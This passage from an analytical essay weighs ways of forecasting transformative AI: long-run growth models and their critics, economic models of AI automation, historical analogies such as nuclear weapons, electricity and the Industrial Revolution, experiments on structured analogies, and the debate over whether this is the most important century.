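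The equation ignores the time inventions take to spread, and the planet receives a limited flow of energy. Roodman adds a simulation in which the economy uses up natural resources faster than they recover, and output explodes for a while before falling to zero. The simulation is not a forecast, because its people don't change their behaviour as resources run out, but it shows that an accelerating economy need not keep accelerating. Roodman takes the equation's infinities as a sign that growth is unstable and could rise very sharply, collapse, or do one after the other.

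### Guesses about the ancient world

The case for continuous acceleration depends heavily on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. A one-off change over a few centuries fits the data at least as well.

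An error in a single population estimate could account for part of the apparent acceleration in growth. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies faster average growth after the year 1 than before it. But if 231 million people were alive in the year 1, about 36% more than Kremer's figure, average growth was the same in both periods. Roodman reports that one database of historical populations puts the uncertainty for that year at 75% in either direction.

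Roodman tested his result by moving all the older output figures up or down by roughly their stated uncertainty. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in the same direction would change the result little, but the test reveals little about the effect of an error in one important year, which could create or remove an acceleration in the data.

His model also underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual world output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even after he updated the model with the preceding data. Three high results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century was a break with the past, which supports Garfinkel's picture of separate jumps.

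Garfinkel mostly tested the claim that growth rises in proportion to size, which means that B is 1. Roodman replies that the important question is whether B is greater than zero, because any positive value eventually leads to infinity. He is right about the mathematics, but it can take a long time, as the 333 years in the table show. The older data also don't settle whether B is positive. When Garfinkel estimated it from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. With growth at 3%, infinity is 67 years away if B is 0.5, but is never reached if B is zero or negative.

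The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to be much use. But he still thought continuous, irregular acceleration was a simpler explanation than several separate periods of growth, each with its own rate and starting date. A model with more adjustable numbers should fit the past better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel replied that hunting, farming and industrial societies differ so much that he expected growth to work differently in each. For instance, farmers can accumulate draft animals and cleared land, while people who move constantly can't accumulate much.

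Karnofsky thinks his case for "the most important century" would hold even if Garfinkel is right. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he argues that if growth has jumped to a faster mode before, it could again, and that Hanson's version of history also implies dramatic change within about a century. Standard economic theory gives him a separate reason to expect explosive growth if machines can do all research and production. He concedes that his argument would be somewhat weaker without the long trend, and that there is no strong reason to expect jumps to follow a pattern.

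I think this answer rebuts the claim that rapid growth would be unprecedented, but it does much less to support a particular date. Christiano summarized what history implies about an acceleration soon as "maybe, maybe not", which he still considered an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the last few decades.

### The slowdown since 1960

Since about 1960, world growth has not accelerated the way Roodman's model predicts, and results have fallen successively lower in the model's expected range. If growth stays at 3% and B is 0.55, the formula for T will put the economy 61 years from infinity in 2050, and still 61 years away in 2100. A predicted date that keeps getting later is a good reason to doubt that the equation still applies.

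The most likely explanation is that one part of Kremer's loop has stopped working. For most of history, extra output meant more surviving children and eventually more inventors. Today, richer countries tend to have lower birth rates. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, even as the country became far richer. Each new idea may also take more research to find than the last.

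AI could restore the feedback loop in a different way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. The same loop can run inside a single company, with revenue as the output, without visibly changing national growth. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, an economy could add researchers by building data centres, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

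This is a good reason to take another acceleration seriously, but we can't use the long record to predict when it would start. Roodman's estimate of B comes from millennia when the inventors were people. It doesn't measure how quickly money turns into computing power, or how much research a data centre can do.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of an approaching explosion in more recent economic data. In his version, machines improve rapidly and can easily replace labour, so they produce a growing share of output and growth speeds up. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, lists what one should then see and what he found:

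| Expected before an explosion | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its price was falling slowly |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over 100 years to dominate |
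| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

These results are fairly strong evidence that no explosion had begun when he collected the data, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century. The paper was circulating in 2015, so it could not include the effects of today's AI. The estimates of a century or more also extend current trends in a straight line, although in an explosion those trends would bend upwards. Capital's share might rise slowly for decades and then very fast, and a test that turns positive only once machines have replaced most workers would give little warning.

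### Models of an economy with advanced AI

Researchers have recently studied directly what would happen if AI automated research or production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if the feedback from better technology and higher output is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

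Economists disagree about which kind of automation matters most. In a review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough to raise growth dramatically by itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds another route to runaway growth, in which AI learns from the data that economic activity creates. More data or machines alone would produce only finite growth, but each makes the other more useful.

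The main argument against a quick explosion is that most work includes steps that are hard to automate, which economists call weak links. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years and AI reduces nine of them to nothing. If the remaining year is a clinical trial that nobody can shorten, drugs will arrive at most ten times as fast, however capable the AI is. A hundredfold speedup would require cutting the trial to about five weeks.

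In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people did in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate. But he considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will raise US growth above the roughly 2% a year of the past 150 years.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that in the United States, the productivity of machines within individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation.

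Their forecasts are much more cautious than the six-year simulation. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they forecast output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. But their paper also includes a scenario in which the rapid improvement seen in computer chips spreads everywhere. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth then reaches 13% by 2040, enough to double the economy in less than six years. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

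So the gap between six years and the next century depends largely on how quickly AI takes over the remaining weak links. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is consistent with this. The evidence that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones suggests that some weak links will last for a while, but it doesn't show whether they will last three years or thirty. The median economist in the survey described earlier, who expected only 3.5% growth under rapid AI progress, seems to expect them to last.

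Most models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when AI could suddenly provide vast numbers of researchers, because some discoveries have to come before others and a million researchers can't all usefully work on the next step at once. The author still thinks automating research would probably lead to an explosion, but later.

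### More output and better lives

We could forecast world output perfectly and still not know whether people's lives will improve. In the figures that Roodman and Kremer use, output grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, but nearly all of the increase came from population growth. Income per person rose by only about 40%, from $400 to $566 a year in 1990 dollars, and most people were still living close to subsistence in 1500.

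Total output and income per person can also move in opposite directions. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and historians think the survivors' incomes rose. Roodman's figures show world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, but only because he filled gaps in the record by assuming that income rises and falls with population. A series built this way can describe the size of the economy reasonably well and still be wrong about whether people's lives were getting better.

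Slow growth would not necessarily mean that AI was safe. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing some of its dangers sooner. Curing a disease requires every step to work, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one. An AI system that is superhuman at programming and not much else might add little to growth and still help a criminal attack the financial system or a virus laboratory.

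Fast growth also would not mean that people were benefiting. Roodman suggests that if AI systems are keeping the economic accounts a century from now, they may include the welfare of artificial minds in world output. Output defined that way could keep doubling even after humans went extinct.

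## How well comparisons with earlier technologies predict

Growth statistics reduce whole eras to a few numbers. Many people instead pick one earlier technology and expect AI to follow a similar course. They usually choose nuclear technology, electricity or the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and each choice leads to different expectations.

A decision about an oil refinery shows how such comparisons can go wrong. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials decided that Milford Haven in Wales was the most comparable site and considered no others. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) recounts that two researchers objected because Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The two sites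 may well have been alike, but the officials had relied on Milford Haven's record before it was long enough to show the risks.

### What makes an analogy work

A historical analogy supports a prediction only if the features the two cases share caused the earlier outcome, through a mechanism that also operates in the new case. Other similarities don't strengthen the prediction, however striking they are, and a single difference can be enough to stop the mechanism from working.

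Some people propose limiting dangerous AI by controlling advanced computer chips, much as governments control uranium and plutonium to limit nuclear weapons. Both technologies require a scarce physical input that few suppliers can make, and a country without that input can't build the technology. But chip controls could fail because anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Both technologies also came out of scientific breakthroughs and alarmed some of the scientists involved, but this has no bearing on whether chip controls would work.

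A single past technology would be limited evidence about AI even if the two were fully comparable. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough measure of how limited. If a forecaster starts with no idea how often an outcome occurs, and then sees it in *s* out of *n* comparable cases, the chance of seeing it next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) under this rule. That is 11/12, or about 92%, after ten out of ten cases, but only 2/3 after one out of one. The real uncertainty about AI is greater, since no past technology is fully comparable.

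### Nuclear technology

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the first years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international agencies and treaties, and safety rules within a country. These are separate analogies, and some are much better than others.

One prediction concerns how long a leader stays ahead. Some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord infers that even with security as tight as that project's, rivals would stay close behind the leading AI developer, leaving it little time for safety work just before it built something very powerful.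 This prediction depends on secrets leaking out of large projects, which seems at least as likely for AI. A stolen model is a finished product, unlike a stolen bomb design, which still required plutonium.

Another prediction concerns how far the technology spreads. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), only ten countries have ever had them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Someone who expects AI to follow this pattern will expect only a few countries to have the most powerful systems. The match is weaker here because the prediction depends on bombs needing rare material that inspectors can detect. Chips aren't radioactive, and AI models, unlike fissile material, can be copied as files. It is also unclear how much treaties limited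 the spread of nuclear weapons, because we can't know what would have happened during the Cold War without them.

The failure of the Baruch Plan may be a better guide to AI. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else. One of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that rivals will refuse any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That conclusion depends on how states treat a rival's advantage, so the technical differences between bombs and software barely weaken it.

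*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, explains that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading, and that it took over a decade to set up the first international authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to limit proliferation, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima frightened world leaders into controlling the bomb.

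Röhrlich also rejects the popular objection that the analogy fails because nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI doesn't. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and states adopted the controls they could agree on, which weren't always the most secure ones. So the lack of a clear line for AI is a weaker reason for pessimism than it seems. An "AI Hiroshima" would also give less reason for optimism than it seems.

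Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify what won't work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Supplying concepts and easing discussion are sound uses, but they produce ideas, not forecasts. Identifying what won't work requires the technologies to be more alike than Hatz acknowledges. A warning that an AI version of the Baruch Plan would fail is a prediction, and it holds only if today's governments would object for the same reasons as Stalin's did.

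The nuclear case is also poor evidence about whether a dangerous technology will turn out well. Vermeer counts the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as an unequivocal success. But with a constant 1% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026 would still have been about 44%, so the record is consistent with either a safe system or a fairly lucky one.

### Electricity

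People who expect AI to change the economy slowly, including many who call it a "normal technology", often cite electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

The gains from electricity were delayed mostly because factories had to be rearranged. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts connected every machine to them. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until an old factory wore out. If AI follows the same pattern, firms will buy it long before they reorganise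 enough to benefit much.

The prediction depends on reorganisation being slow, and AI differs from electricity in two ways that could shorten the delay. AI reaches customers over the existing internet, whereas electricity needed new wires to every building. This removes one source of delay, though not the main one. More importantly, AI might be able to plan and carry out much of the reorganisation, which electric motors couldn't do. That would weaken the main cause of the delay. But if contracts, regulations and managers who don't want to change prevent this, the comparison with electricity should predict well for at least the first decade or two.

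In early electrical safety, insurers, who had to pay for fires, acted faster than public authorities. New York's fire underwriters issued wiring standards in 1881, and a national code followed in 1897. New York State passed a law in 1884 requiring companies in its largest cities to bury their wires, but many wires stayed overhead. In 1889 a crowd watched a lineman die in the wires above a Manhattan street, and the city then began cutting down dangerous wires. Edison used the public's fear to campaign against alternating current, which his competitors sold, although burying the wires would have dealt with the danger more directly.

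If AI followed this pattern, serious regulation would come after visible deaths, and companies would try to turn it against their rivals. The pattern worked tolerably well for electricity because each accident was small and had an obvious cause, and people could fix the problem before the next one. It would work much less well if an early AI accident were enormous, or if harm built up unnoticed. Insurers couldn't solve this problem either, because no insurer can pay for a catastrophe larger than its own assets. Nuclear power is a closer match for that kind of risk. Countries made plant operators liable for accidents, capped their liability, and required insurance or provided a government guarantee.

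### The Industrial Revolution

The comparison with industrial Britain bears most directly on whether AI will be good for people. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Someone who started work in 1790 could have reached old age without seeing much of the gain. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by about 123% compared with 90%.

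Allen named the slow period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen argues that new machines made capital more valuable, so profits took a growing share of income. Owners reinvested those profits, which eventually gave each worker enough machinery to raise productivity and wages. Other historians' wage figures show a shorter or milder pause, so its length is less certain than the fact that most of the improvement came late.

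If AI follows this course, owners of AI companies and data centres will gain first, and workers will wait decades for their share. Owners will gain as long as AI makes capital more valuable, but workers will eventually gain only if machines still need people. Power looms needed people to tend them, so more looms eventually meant more demand for workers. If AI systems could do nearly every job, including tending other AI systems, adding more of them might not raise wages, and the pause might never end.

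Political differences, however, favour today's workers. Most British workers couldn't vote in 1840, and they had no unemployment insurance. Workers in today's democracies can vote for taxes and transfers as soon as their incomes fall behind, provided their votes still have influence once the economy needs less of their labour. So the comparison gives good reason to worry about who benefits early on, but much less reason to be confident that wages will recover by themselves.

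### RAND's four cases

Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with four technologies that governments and scientists have tried to control since the Second World War.

| Technology | What happened | Vermeer's lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States focused on controlling materials, weapons tests and missiles | An international agency might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor |
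| The Internet | The US government paid for early research, then left standards to open, private bodies | Similar arrangements might suit AI that poses little risk |
| Encryption | The US government restricted exports until around 2000, but determined users got strong encryption anyway | Governments should be wary of relying on controls over software |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused risky experiments in the 1970s, but one produced gene-edited babies in 2018 | A pause needs agreement about the risks and trusted organisations to arrange it |

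US export controls on encryption are the clearest failure. The government classed strong encryption products as munitions and blocked their sale abroad, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. The controls probably slowed the spread of encryption, but they also cost American software companies sales and led engineers to build deliberately weak options into technical standards. In 2023 researchers found such a weakness in a radio standard that police and emergency services use around the world. AI models are also software, although for now they depend more on specialised hardware than encryption did.

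Genetic engineering has produced both a successful pause and a failed one. In the 1970s biologists agreed to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and settled on conditions for resuming the work. Four decades later, biologists called for a similar pause on editing human embryos, but a scientist in China edited them anyway and later went to prison. Vermeer attributes the different outcomes to the first dispute involving a small community and mostly technical questions about safety, while the second involved more money, more people and ethical disagreements. Anyone who cites genetic engineering as a precedent for pausing AI therefore has to say which case they mean. Vermeer thinks AI currently looks more like the second, because developers, including many who had signed a 2023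 call for a pause, ignored it.

To decide which case to follow, a policymaker has to know how dangerous AI will be, how much it will cost to build, and whether inspectors will be able to track what it runs on. Those are among the main things people hope to learn from historical comparisons. Vermeer's cases are therefore more useful for planning what to do if AI turns out a certain way than for predicting how it will turn out. Vermeer acknowledges the limits and quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

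### California's narrower lessons

California's governor asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024, the same month he vetoed a prominent AI safety bill. The result, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also relies on history, but for much more modest purposes. It mostly looks at what companies knew about their products, what they told the public, and who could check their claims.

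Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they publicly stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. The public learned what the companies knew mainly through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies at least $200 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. Exxon's scientists projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

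Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require AI developers to disclose what they know about risks and should let independent experts check it. They say they aren't accusing AI companies of sharing the tobacco companies' motives. They also point out differences between the two cases. For example, a person can choose not to smoke but can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

The comparison with tobacco and oil companies is more useful than most historical comparisons because it relies on a general incentive. A company that knows more than outsiders about its product's dangers, and would lose money by revealing them, has a reason to keep quiet, whether it sells cigarettes or software. This holds regardless of how capable AI becomes or how quickly. But these cases can't show how often companies hide dangers. They are famous because the companies were caught, and a company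 that promptly reported and fixed a danger would rarely become a case study.

The third main case, about timing, is a program that a graduate student released in 1988. It was meant to count the computers on the Internet, but it got into 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day and disabled or slowed so many that it became national news. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but the authorities prosecuted the student and left the network's design largely alone. By 2002 the flaws were too deeply built in to remove easily. Bommasani and colleagues infer that safety is easiest to add early. They balance these failures with three successes, in pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, where regulation reduced harm without ruining the industry. Six cases chosen because they were instructive can show that early regulation sometimes works, but they can't be used to estimate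 how often.

### Experiments with structured analogies

Few people have tested whether analogies improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts so experts wouldn't recognise them, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each.

Some experts simply predicted the outcome. Others used "structured analogies", which meant listing as many similar cases as they could, noting similarities and differences, rating each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matching its ending to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers always used the outcome of an expert's highest-rated case as the forecast. For instance, one expert compared the hostile takeover with a bank takeover (8 out of 10), a forced merger of government agencies (4) and a merger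 of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had gone through at about the price first offered, so that became the forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' own predictions after listing analogies | 42% |
| Fixed rule applied to the analogies | 46% |
| Fixed rule, experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Fixed rule, experts with two or more | 56% |
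| Fixed rule, two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The journal version, Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), gives the same main results. In the 22 cases where experts departed from their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. In a related study of unaided forecasts, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%, according to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

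The evidence for structured analogies is encouraging but thin. A good part of the gain comes from one conflict, the dispute over the dam. Without it, forecasts made with structured analogies were right 39% of the time, and those made with unaided judgment 29%. The 60% figure is based on only 23 forecasts. The researchers also didn't assign experts to methods at random, and people who can recall several relevant cases may be better forecasters whether or not they use the method.

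Later tests also found that analogies improved forecasts, but the gains were smaller or less certain. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes, one of which subsidised laptops for students. A simpler version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves, improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgment, while two rounds of the Delphi method improved it by 27%. A group of five who compared analogies over dinner did best, with a 54.4% improvement, but a single group could easily have been lucky. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, found the same order for a disguised space mission. Analogies were more accurate than unaided judgment,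 and group discussion was more accurate than both. They also cite a review of ten comparisons in which structured analogies reduced errors by 40% on average.

Forecasting a century of AI is unlike the forecasting in any of these studies. A pay dispute has a handful of possible endings that researchers can list in advance. Thousands of pay disputes have already ended, and some of the experts had taken part in one. People in new disputes want much the same things as people in old ones, so similar causes shape the outcome. But nobody has lived through the arrival of machines that can do most human work, and the possible endings include some that nobody has thought of. A century also gives people time to react to the forecast.

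The method is better suited to shorter-term questions about AI, such as whether a union will win limits on automation or whether two governments will sign a particular agreement. These are conflicts between people, and they have many precedents.

### One question, three answers

Even a careful forecaster can get very different answers by choosing different reference classes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and fifty years of computing, and treats the comparisons as complementary. Treating them this way is reasonable for listing concerns, but it doesn't work for a question that needs one answer.

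Suppose an accident in 2027 convinces governments and developers that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous. The table estimates the year in which shared safety rules would first be in place by taking one case from each of three classes and adding its delay to 2027.

| Reference class | Case | Delay | Answer for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by a small scientific community | Combining DNA: pause in 1974, agreed conditions in 1975 | 1 year | 2028 |
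| Technologies with military value | Nuclear weapons: Hiroshima in 1945, IAEA in 1957 | 12 years | 2039 |
| Open digital networks | The Internet: attack in 1988, flaws still built in by 2002 | More than 14 years | After 2041, if ever |

All three classes sound sensible, because a few hundred researchers understand the most advanced AI systems, the systems have military uses, and they are software that runs on networks. Someone who wants to argue that there is plenty of time can choose the first class, and someone who wants to argue for acting before any accident can choose the third, both without getting any facts wrong.

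The answers vary even within a class. If "shared rules" means the 1968 treaty instead of the agency, the nuclear delay is 23 years and the answer is 2050. If the case for the first class is human embryo editing, that class no longer supports a prediction that shared rules will come quickly, because scientists called for a pause in 2015 and countries' policies still differed widely years later.

### Limiting the choice

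Forecasters do better with a reference class than without one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He asked the most experienced member about similar teams. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight. That class was easy to choose because there had been many similar teams. For AI, where the choice is much harder, the following procedure would make it more difficult to pick a class for its answer:

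1. Define the question precisely, including when the clock starts and what would count as an answer.
2. Write down the mechanism that is supposed to produce the outcome, and use it to set a rule for which cases qualify, before looking up how they ended.
3. Ask several people to list qualifying cases separately, including obscure ones and failures.
4. Have people who don't know the preferred answer rate how well each case fits the mechanism.
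5. Decide in advance how to turn the ratings into a forecast, and publish the answer from every class that qualifies.

Green and Armstrong's results give some support to the third and fifth steps, since experts with more analogies did better, and a fixed rule beat the experts' own final judgments. Green and Armstrong also tried four other rules after the fact, which scored 39% or 40%, all worse than the rule they had chosen beforehand.

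In the AI example, the mechanism might be that developers resist rules that would make them lose a lot of money or power. The DNA research of 1974 would then probably not qualify, because it was still mostly academic, and the answer of 2028 would lose its support. Tobacco would qualify. Its delay is two years if counted from the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, but 12 years if counted from a large study published in 1954, which is why the first step matters. It would also matter whether one line of text on a cigarette packet counts as a safety rule.

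The procedure can't increase the number of historical cases, and a forecaster who already knows the history can still write a rule that favours the answer they want. Disguising the cases, as Green and Armstrong did with their conflicts, would help. But this is harder with famous technologies than with a nurses' strike, because nearly all experts would recognise the atomic bomb.

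## The claim that this century decides the long-run future

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons, electricity and steam engines assume that it will resemble something that has happened before. Some people make the bolder claim that AI's arrival will matter more for the long-run future than anything before or after it. Only one century can be the most important, so nobody can check this claim against earlier examples. People have debated it mostly using philosophy and probability theory.

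The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called our era "the hinge of history". He made the claim in passing, with almost no argument, as MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). Karnofsky's "most important century" essays (2021) give an argument that depends on AI.

### Karnofsky's argument

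Karnofsky starts with a kind of AI he calls PASTA, which could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thinks such systems could make the world economy grow by 100% a year or more, so one century might contain as much change as many ordinary ones. The table shows the probability he gives each step of the argument if the steps above it hold, and the product of those probabilities.

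| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds PASTA, or something close to it, by 2100 | About 67% | 67% |
| Soon afterwards, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events | At least 50% | At least 33% |
| Whatever becomes the main force can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy that lasts billions of years | At least 50% | At least 17% |

In the middle step, power might pass to misaligned AI or to "digital people" (computer simulations of human minds). Karnofsky puts the overall chance that this is the most important century "in one sense or another" at 15–30%, which roughly fits the totals.

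The steps rest on very different amounts of evidence. Surveys, growth models and tests of AI systems provide evidence about whether someone will build PASTA, but there is almost no direct evidence about whether a civilisation could stay stable for billions of years. Even if all three steps hold, the future could be wonderful or terrible, and perhaps nobody alive today could change it.

The claim about PASTA is also plausible even without looking at the details of AI. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy report that uses a hypothetical person who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has succeeded. The report's best guess is that in 2021 this person should have given human-level AI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. People had been trying for only 65 years and were rapidly increasing their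 effort, so the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

### Why transformative AI is not enough

An early reader of the series objected that "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this is the most important century" are very different claims. Suppose AI brings a change as large as the industrial revolution, and five more changes of that size follow before humanity reaches a stable state. If the six fall in different centuries and each is equally likely to matter most, our century has only a one in six chance of being the most important. But the number of later changes hardly affects what anyone should do about AI now.

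Another reader replied that AI might speed up progress so much that several of those revolutions happen this century. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption about what happens after transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ and gave the stronger one a lower probability. He kept the slogan because "extraordinarily important century" seemed too weak for what he meant.

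Anyone who argues that transformative AI makes this the most important century has to show that no later change will matter as much and that later generations can't undo AI's effects. They also have to show that no earlier century mattered more. Someone who could have changed the outcome of the Second World War might have had more influence than anyone today over who builds advanced AI and with what values. The usual answer is that nobody in 1940 could have foreseen such effects. That may be right, but it makes a century's importance depend on what people know as well as on what happens.

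### MacAskill's argument from priors

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly at that time, instead of investing it for later. This definition depends on what the person knows, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of human history, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as influential.

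His main argument is that any particular century is extremely unlikely to be the most influential. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he supposes civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. That gives an expected future of at least 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a one-in-a-million chance.

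Under Bayes' rule, reaching even odds would then require evidence that is about a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The table shows how much this requirement depends on the starting probability. Karnofsky, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have each used at least one of these figures.

| Starting probability | Evidence needed to reach 10% | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
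|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,111 times likelier | 999,999 times likelier |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 | 99,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.1 | 19 |

MacAskill estimates that a randomised medical trial with a barely significant result multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by about three. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 counts as decisive by one common standard. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology can be much stronger evidence than a good trial.

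People have often believed they lived at a decisive moment. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later. MacAskill guesses that people in at least one in a hundred ordinary centuries would have had apparently strong evidence that theirs was the decisive one. If so, our apparent evidence can't multiply the odds by more than about 100, which would raise a starting chance of one in 100,000 to at most about one in 1,000.

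MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Humans all live on one planet, and the economy is growing much faster than it can keep growing for long. If it grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within the next 10,000 years of unusual growth, spreading that chance evenly over the 100 centuries gives each one 0.1%. In 2019 he put the chance for this century between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the estimate felt "very made-up and very unstable".

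Karnofsky also reaches one in 1,000 before considering AI, by supposing a 10% chance that humanity launches a galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years. He acknowledges that his final estimate is about 100 times higher. The two therefore disagree less about the starting point than about the conclusion, mostly because they differ in how much they trust the specific arguments about AI.

### Why early centuries might count for more

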